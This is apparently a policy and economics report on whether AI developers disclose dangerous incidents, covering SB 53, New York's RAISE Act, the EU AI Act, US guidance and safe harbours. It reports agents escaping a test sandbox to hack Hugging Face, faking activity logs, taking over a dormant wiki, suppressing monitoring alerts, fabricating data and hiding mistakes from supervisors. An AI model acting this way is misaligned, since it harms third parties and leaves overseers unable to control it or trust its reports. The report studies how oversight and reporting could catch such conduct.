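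A duty to test also has to specify the test, or developers could comply by testing lightly. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model a seller that does not know its product's quality and chooses how to test it. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. This is a reason for someone other than the AI developer to set the test's pass mark and its minimum time and tools.

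### Whether unravelling happens in practice

Salad dressing provides one of the clearest tests of the theory. Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory, makers could reveal fat content cheaply and credibly, but Dranove and Jin report that many makers of fattier dressings chose not to. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so a missing label did not mean that a dressing was among the fattiest. The fattiest dressings lost significant sales once their makers had to label them, so buyers had evidently not been suspicious enough of missing labels.

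Health insurers followed a similar pattern. Only about half of US health maintenance organizations, a type of insurance plan, released their quality scores through the main accrediting body. The cost of measurement does not explain this well, because some plans were measured and then told the body to withhold their results. Plans that published were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality.

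Restaurants have also tended not to advertise their hygiene inspections until the law required it. After Los Angeles County introduced posted hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Most of the improvement came from better hygiene in restaurants and home kitchens, and little from diners switching to cleaner restaurants. Compulsory disclosure can therefore make a product safer even if few customers change what they buy.

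Laboratory experiments help to explain why withholding bad news often works. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal a score and receivers guess what it was. Senders revealed good scores and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and senders predicted this fairly accurately. In an earlier version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that receivers guessed better after seeing how often senders with each score had revealed it.

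Feedback of this kind is rare in AI. A customer who wrongly trusts a silent developer may never find out, because the incident may never become public. Regulators and large investors have more practice and more at stake, so they should be harder to fool than the students and shoppers in most of this research. But they may also have more reason to avoid confronting a company they depend on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on AI companies, scoring them on 100 kinds of public information, from training data to incident reporting. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The fall does not show that companies became much more secretive, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the standard for several was higher. But some companies did stop disclosing information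 they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

Participation also fell. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 14 the year before. Seven others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One company said its team was too busy. These companies would presumably have taken part if customers or investors had treated refusal as a sign of bad practices.

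The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. This differs from unravelling, in which each company would try to distinguish itself from the one below it.

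Other results fit the theory better. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before signing a contract and may be more suspicious of missing answers. Companies were most secretive about subjects where disclosure can hurt them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 on the resources that went into their models, including training data and computing power. Such details can help competitors, and details of training data can also help copyright holders who want to sue.

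The index measures how much companies disclose, so it cannot show whether those that disclose less have worse safety records. Economists could check whether salad dressings without fat labels were higher in fat only because a law later required every maker to print the fat content.

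## Which events the law requires developers to report

A developer can legally stay silent about an event that falls outside a reporting law's definition, and California and the EU define reportable events differently. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to them. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models.

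KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. Once the models had escaped their sandbox, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

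### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Any of four events counts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or copies them out without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
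- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The OpenAI breach was of a listed kind, but on a much smaller scale.

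That left only the deception category. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found agents faking parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI's monitoring. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, so the exclusion arguably did not apply.

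The outcome then depends on the words "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the breach revealed little about the danger to the public, because the company had removed safeguards that its released models have. A critic could reasonably reply that agents able to escape a test and falsify their logs are more dangerous than anyone had assumed.

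Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but developers can't tell from either remark which incidents they must report.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

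The law also has gaps in whom it covers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents, but the fine applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Reporting is voluntary for incidents involving a model below the computing threshold, whatever the model did. Matias and Zhang argue that computing thresholds cannot account for agents, and that better criteria would consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

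The state might still learn of an event that is not a critical safety incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary would mention an escape only if the developer thought it relevant to the assessment.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, it required a judgement about risk, but it did not require deception.

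### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had a definition much like SB 1047's, and the Hugging Face breach would probably have met it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 and gave it that law's narrower definition. A similar breach in 2027 could therefore fall below the threshold in New York as well.

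New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline makes no difference if the developer decides an event is not reportable. Matias and Zhang also argue that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest infrastructure that would make reporting cheaper.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

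- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum number of victims and no dollar amount. But its reporting requirement still depends on harm, and it is debatable whether a few days of unauthorized access amounts to serious harm to property.

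OpenAI signed a code of practice that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The code sets a separate deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. The Hugging Face breach fits that description without anyone having to estimate the cost of the damage or the risk of a future catastrophe. This is probably the main reason the same event led to a report in the EU but not in California.

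Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A likely example of such an incident had already occurred when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, but, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, it was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm.

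Another gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the models involved in July included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it had no duty to report to the AI Office. This exemption could cover some of the most informative events, because developers tend to test their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

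The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026, after the breach. The threat of an immediate fine therefore cannot explain why OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that someone had hacked it, so staying silent had become risky for OpenAI anyway.

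| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new state agency | AI Office |
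| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Was the July breach reportable? | No, according to state officials | Not yet in force | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |

The EU deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report. In July, the developer did not learn this until days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

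Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies from August 2, 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Federal guidance in the United States

No US federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI was not publicly traded. All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data leaks, but these laws would apply most directly to the company that lost the data, which in this case was the victim.

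In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day after his appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance with ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

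The guidance counts it as a control incident when an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being told to. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but had not told them to leave the test environment, so the July breach was a control incident as soon as they left, and would have been one even if they had never reached Hugging Face. The takeover of the German wiki probably qualifies too.

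A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If an agent tried to reach the internet and a firewall stopped it, that would probably count. The guidance provides channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. It therefore covers much more than any of the laws, but a developer that ignores it faces no penalty.

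Even this definition leaves developers some discretion. "Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an adversarial source, such as a web page with hidden instructions for any agent that reads it. A developer that blames an escape on such a page can treat the escape as an ordinary cyberattack. An investigator would need a record of everything the agent had read to check that explanation.

Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to comply with that document instead, but if it does, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law. If the office designated the October guidance, its wider definition would bind any developer that opted in. But few developers would opt in, because they could keep the narrower duty.

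Federal agencies are still working out how the system should operate. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists information sharing and evidence collection among areas for future work.

China requires network operators to report relatively serious network security incidents within hours, under general rules in force since November 2025. These rules concern damage to networks and data, so they would apply most directly to a company in Hugging Face's position. They are poorly suited to incidents in which a model crosses its developer's limits without damaging anything.

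### OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published before the breach, lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the possible sources for its risk assessments. These are the EU and California terms, and neither fits an event like the wiki takeover well, so the framework had no obvious place for one.

In early September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki takeover, and said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the framework that followed on September 16. The framework concerns misalignment, which occurs when a model's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values. Alongside it, OpenAI described six incidents from the previous six months, all involving models still in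 development. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people supervising them.

None of these events seems to involve injury or damage on the scale at which SB 53 requires a report, so OpenAI was disclosing more than it had to. But OpenAI decides which events to publish, and the total of six is hard to interpret without knowing how many it considered.

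In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. That count is much larger than the earlier one, but the two may use different definitions, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor. Outsiders cannot tell without the details.

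The complaint's opening page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so an event can fall below a reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit against its developer. Officials from 15 states had already demanded information from OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Demands and subpoenas can be a poor substitute for a report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson described the company's response to the breach as extensive and transparent, and said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

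That complaint may help to explain why OpenAI now wants a stronger law. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI has already suffered much of the harm that comes from disclosing its failures, and a wider duty would make its rivals disclose theirs too.

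### Classifying events just below the threshold

A reporting threshold makes small differences in classification worth a lot of money. In the running example, reporting costs Developer A $20 million, and not reporting costs it $6 million on average. If A's escape falls just above the threshold, classifying it just below saves A an average of $14 million.

A's staff could do this without lying. Under SB 53, they could treat a falsified log as a malfunction rather than deception. They could describe the test as one designed to elicit deception, especially if its written purpose was broad. Or they could accept that the event increased catastrophic risk but judge that the increase was not material. Each judgement might be sincere, but the people making it work for the company that a report would harm.

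SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives developers little extra reason to report an incident. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting.

The EU's maximum fine could be large enough to make A report, but only if the regulator can prove that the event was reportable. Suppose A has annual revenue of $10 billion, so a 3% fine would be $300 million. A one in ten chance of paying it would raise the average cost of silence by $30 million, to $36 million, and A would report. A vague definition of a reportable event would have the same effect as a smaller fine. If it left the regulator only a 40% chance of proving its case, the fine would add just $12 million, silence would cost $18 million, and A would not report.

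OpenAI has already faced a borderline case. Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary internal work, SB 53's exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The duty to report would then depend on whether the agents had used deception and whether the event showed a materially increased risk. OpenAI decides this first, and the public cannot check its decision because incident reports are confidential.

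Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A state office that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether developers had no critical incidents, missed them or classified them as something else.

Lawmakers could reduce this discretion by basing the duty to report on observable facts, such as whether an agent connected to a computer outside its test environment or altered a log. Investigators could check such facts later without debating how much the risk had increased. The law could also require developers to record each event they considered reporting but did not, along with their reasons. A developer that had classified 80 escapes as immaterial would then have to defend the overall pattern as well as each decision.

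### GovAI's recommendations

The policy brief that GovAI published on September 18, 2026 proposes wider duties and more follow-up. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent acted.
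5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two would probably have made the July breach reportable in California. The third still depends on a vague phrase, "sufficiently serious", but the developer will already have reported the event, so a regulator can decide whether it qualifies instead of the developer.

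The investigation of the July breach shows why independence matters. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, permission to investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. They could therefore explain much about the agents' behaviour but little about OpenAI's. According to GovAI, the EU does not require an independent investigation either, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the industry.

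Rules on preserving data also need to allow for problems that are discovered late. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short when a problem develops gradually. Outside researchers who searched a web security service's records in 2026 found possible traces of agent activity from as early as November 2025. A developer that had deleted its logs after six months could not have confirmed whether the earliest traces came from its agents.

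### The case against wide thresholds

The main argument for a narrow threshold is that investigators may miss serious reports among trivial ones. Suppose developers have four serious incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite from other fields. A rule covering both would produce 1,204 reports a year. If a state office can investigate only 100 of them and picks at random, each serious incident has an 8% chance of being investigated. If the rule covered only serious incidents, the office could investigate all four.

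Heavy penalties for failing to report can make reports less informative. In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts modelled the reports of suspicious transactions that banks send to governments. In his model, when fines for missing a suspicious transaction are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting harmless ones as well, and investigators learn less. An AI developer could do the same out of caution, or could deliberately hide one damaging report among hundreds of unimportant ones.

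Sorting the reports would solve much of the problem. Suppose a first check flags nine in ten serious incidents and wrongly flags one in twenty near misses. The office would then have about 64 reports to investigate, well within its capacity, though it would miss a serious incident about once every two and a half years. AI models could do some of this sorting, as Anthropic's did when the company searched its own transcripts.

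But the office can sort reports only by what they contain. SB 53's form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what reports about attacks on AI agents should include. Their list covers the agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used, and they suggest that similar descriptions could help with incidents that an agent causes. More detail would make serious reports easier to find, but the reports would take more work to write and do more damage if they leaked. The experts warned that the reporting system could become a target for attackers.

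As a compromise, the law could require immediate reports of serious events and leave the rest to a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim draw on nine safety-critical industries to discuss how mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together. If reporting near misses were purely voluntary, AI companies that see no benefit in it would probably leave most of them unreported. Developers could instead send a full report promptly when an agent gets outside its limits, and a quarterly table of blocked attempts that includes the number of runs they searched. A regulator could read a year of these tables in an afternoon and ask for the logs behind any figure that looked too low.

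## Penalties, detection and protection for those who report themselves

Even when the law clearly requires a report, a developer may be better off hiding the event. Lawmakers can change this by fining concealment, making discovery more likely, or protecting developers that come forward. Economists have compared these tools since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters and other ordinary offenders.

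### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Whether Developer A gains by reporting an incident it knows about depends on five quantities:

- c, the cost of reporting, such as lost business and lawsuits
- R, any penalty the government imposes after a self-report
- q, the chance that an unreported event comes to light anyway
- d, A's loss if that happens, before any fine
- F, the fine for concealment

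Reporting costs A c + R for certain. Silence costs d + F if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, which averages q(d + F). A therefore reports if:

c + R ≤ q(d + F)

In the running example, c is $20 million, d is $60 million and R is zero. If the chance of discovery is 10%, A reports only if 20 ≤ 0.1 × (60 + F), so the fine F must be at least $140 million.

A safe harbour is a promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it, or to use it only within limits. If a safe harbour removes the $12 million of legal exposure that a report creates, c falls to $8 million and a fine of $20 million is enough. Cutting the cost of a report by $12 million has the same effect as raising the fine by $120 million, because A bears the cost of every report but pays the fine only one time in ten.

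| Chance of discovery | Fine needed without a safe harbour | Fine needed with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $940 million | $340 million |
| 5% | $340 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $140 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $40 million | None |
| 33.3% | None | None |

These figures assume that A cares only about average costs, but real managers may not. Some will report at lower odds of detection because they dread a scandal, while others will expect to have left the company before anyone finds out.

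In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a government can save on enforcement by letting offenders who confess pay slightly less than they could expect to pay, on average, for keeping quiet. Offenders will then confess, so the government no longer has to track them down, and they have almost as much reason as before to obey the law. Arun Malik, writing about pollution in 1993, pointed out that a regulator using self-reporting can inspect less often but has to impose penalties more often, so it saves money only if penalties are cheap to impose.

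Robert Innes added in 1999 that offenders who confess can also clean up the damage, while those who hide may not. For AI, this may be the largest benefit of self-reporting. Once A reports the flaw that let its agent out, rivals can fix it in their own systems, but a fine two years later comes too late to help them much.

### Why detection matters more than the fines now in law

California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Without a safe harbour, A then reports only if 20 ≤ 61q, which requires at least a 33% chance of discovery. With no fine, the threshold would also round to 33%. New York's maximum of $3 million for later violations would lower it to 32%. Under either law, the fine hardly affects A's decision because it is so much smaller than the $60 million A would lose in the scandal.

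Raising the chance of discovery by one percentage point adds at least $600,000 to the average cost of not reporting, compared with $100,000 from California's maximum fine.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but 3% of a company's annual revenue reaches $140 million only if that revenue is about $4.7 billion or more.

The economist Gary Becker noted in 1968 that a government can deter offenders more cheaply by raising fines than by catching more of them. But the $140 million fine that his reasoning supports would be hard to justify for hiding an escape that hurt nobody, and a small developer could not pay it.

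The chance of discovery also varies between incidents. An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's servers, but one that switches off A's own monitoring may leave traces that only A can read. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the fine would have to be $940 million, and a safe harbour would lower it only to $340 million. No likely fine is that large, so someone outside the developer needs access to its logs.

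Developers can also influence how likely they are to be penalized. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. In the model, regulators need evidence to punish the vendor. The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to meet buyers' requirements, because making it easier to audit would cost money and make a penalty more likely.

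In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor takes no precautions. The vendor's precautions reduce it to 37% when customers find it hard to switch vendors and nobody audits independently, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when there is also a strong independent audit. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact numbers mean little, but the vendor's reasoning is plausible. If the chance of discovery depends on A's own logs, A has a reason to keep poor logs.

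Evidence from environmental law suggests that detection and protection both encourage firms to report themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that disclose their own violations. In 2008 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Recent enforcement probably made managers expect an inspector to find the violation anyway. AI developers may think the same way each time outside researchers expose another breakout.

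### From warnings to protection in the United States

In autumn 2026, the US government first threatened AI developers with consequences, then moved towards protecting those that report. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected liability exemptions for AI labs. He told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold developers liable for what they build, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026).

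It was unclear how much of a threat lawsuits posed. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted whether US law covered rogue agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who would pay. A developer that doubts it would lose in court has less reason to fear discovery.

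In mid-October the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not specify a penalty. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that adopting its charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so A could not have put a figure on F.

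The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could do more than issue warnings. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported that month in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

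Subpoenas from the inquiry can uncover incidents that a developer has kept quiet about, which raises q, but they also make it riskier to keep frank internal records. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's four leaders, so a developer that reports an incident to the task force would be telling the head of an agency that may be investigating that developer.

The task force met again on November 12. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites an official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private. According to this official, the task force advised federal agencies to relax their cybersecurity liability policies so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The task force argued that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information,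 and it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

The administration's public statement was narrower. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a spokesperson described options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. These companies are more often victims of AI agents than developers of them. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that the task force had discussed approaches but had adopted no rule or legal protection.

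In December, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reported, drawing on Bloomberg, that the administration plans to send agencies a presidential memorandum on a safe harbour for reporting cyber threats. The memorandum would direct agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents. The safe harbour would cover incidents that no law requires companies to disclose, and agencies would have 12 months to prepare their measures. Companies would still be responsible for cleaning up after an incident and preventing a repeat.

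The memorandum would build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on December 11, 2026.

Federal agencies can promise not to act against a developer themselves, but they cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Suppose federal agencies account for $4 million of A's $12 million in legal exposure. A federal safe harbour would then reduce the cost of reporting from $20 million to $16 million, and at a 10% chance of discovery A would still stay silent unless the fine reached $100 million. California's emergency office can also pass reports on, and one recipient's promise may not bind the next.

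A developer that expects protection soon has a reason to delay its report until the terms are final. If the protection is temporary, the government also has to specify whether it covers all reports filed during the period or only stops agencies from acting until the period ends. If an agency can bring a case in month 13 over a report from month 11, the promise offers little protection. A government that moved from threats to protection in four weeks could also move back just as quickly, after developers have filed reports they can't take back.

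### Immunity, limits on evidence and capped penalties

Safe harbours differ in what they protect. Immunity is the broadest, because it prevents any penalty for the incident itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and transparency. In principle, immunity lets companies be completely open. Aviation regulators have long done something similar by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

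An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over some large-scale harms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. To qualify, a developer must publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This looks like a bad arrangement for the public, because a general safety report can leave out a particular escape. A developer could therefore be protected from lawsuits over a disaster without having revealed the near misses that might have helped prevent it.

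A narrower protection bars anyone from using the report as evidence against the developer, but still lets regulators and plaintiffs bring a case with evidence from elsewhere. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, keeps required reports, and documents that a company creates solely to prepare them, out of evidence in court.

A safe harbour's scope is hard to set because investigators can use a report to find other evidence. If developer A reports that an agent escaped through a particular server on March 3, a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for that server's logs. A safe harbour that covers only the report may therefore reduce A's legal exposure very little. But if it covered everything investigators found by using the report, A could file a report to make damaging logs unusable as evidence.

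US criminal law faces the same problem with witnesses whom prosecutors compel to testify. Since 1972, prosecutors who later charge such a witness have had to show that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. For AI incidents, a simpler rule would protect the report and any analysis written for it, but not logs that the developer was already required to keep. A developer could then explain its mistakes candidly, while the underlying facts remained available to others.

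A capped penalty leaves the developer liable but makes the amount smaller and more predictable. Under a roughly similar policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty while still recovering what the firm saved by breaking the law. Competition authorities are often more lenient than this toward the first member of a cartel to confess.

In the reporting condition, a cap limits R but leaves lawsuits and lost customers in c. It would do little for A, whose R is already zero. It would help more in the EU, where the largest possible penalty comes from the regulator. Even there, a developer must trust that the cap applies to its case before it reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. Clearer liability would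 help here, since a developer that cannot estimate its penalty may plan for the worst one.

### Whether protection makes developers less careful

The main objection to safe harbours is that developers will take fewer precautions if incidents cost them less. Whether this happens depends on whether they would have reported incidents without the safe harbour. Without any new rules, A keeps quiet and an escape costs it $6 million on average. With a safe harbour and a $20 million fine for concealment, A reports the escape, which costs it $8 million. A then has slightly more reason to prevent escapes than before, when most of those it concealed went undetected.

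Suppose a better test environment would cost $700,000 and make an escape ten percentage points less likely. It would save A an average of $600,000 under current rules and $800,000 with the safe harbour and the fine, so A would buy it only in the second case.

The objection is stronger where developers would have reported anyway. With a $140 million fine and no safe harbour, A reports and loses $20 million. Adding a safe harbour cuts the loss to $8 million, which gives A less reason to take care. The government could restore that incentive by charging A a penalty of up to $12 million for the incident itself. A would still report, since its total loss of up to $20 million would be no more than its expected loss from staying silent, 0.1 × (60 + 140) = $20 million. This is Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, in which a developer that confesses has to lose only slightly less than it would expect to lose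 by staying silent.

Supporters of safe harbours reply that the law can protect the report without exempting the developer from paying for the harm. Under such a law, Bessent's September demand for liability would be compatible with the December plan. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability tied to outcomes encourages precautions even when regulators struggle to get evidence from the vendor, though in practice somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to the right company.

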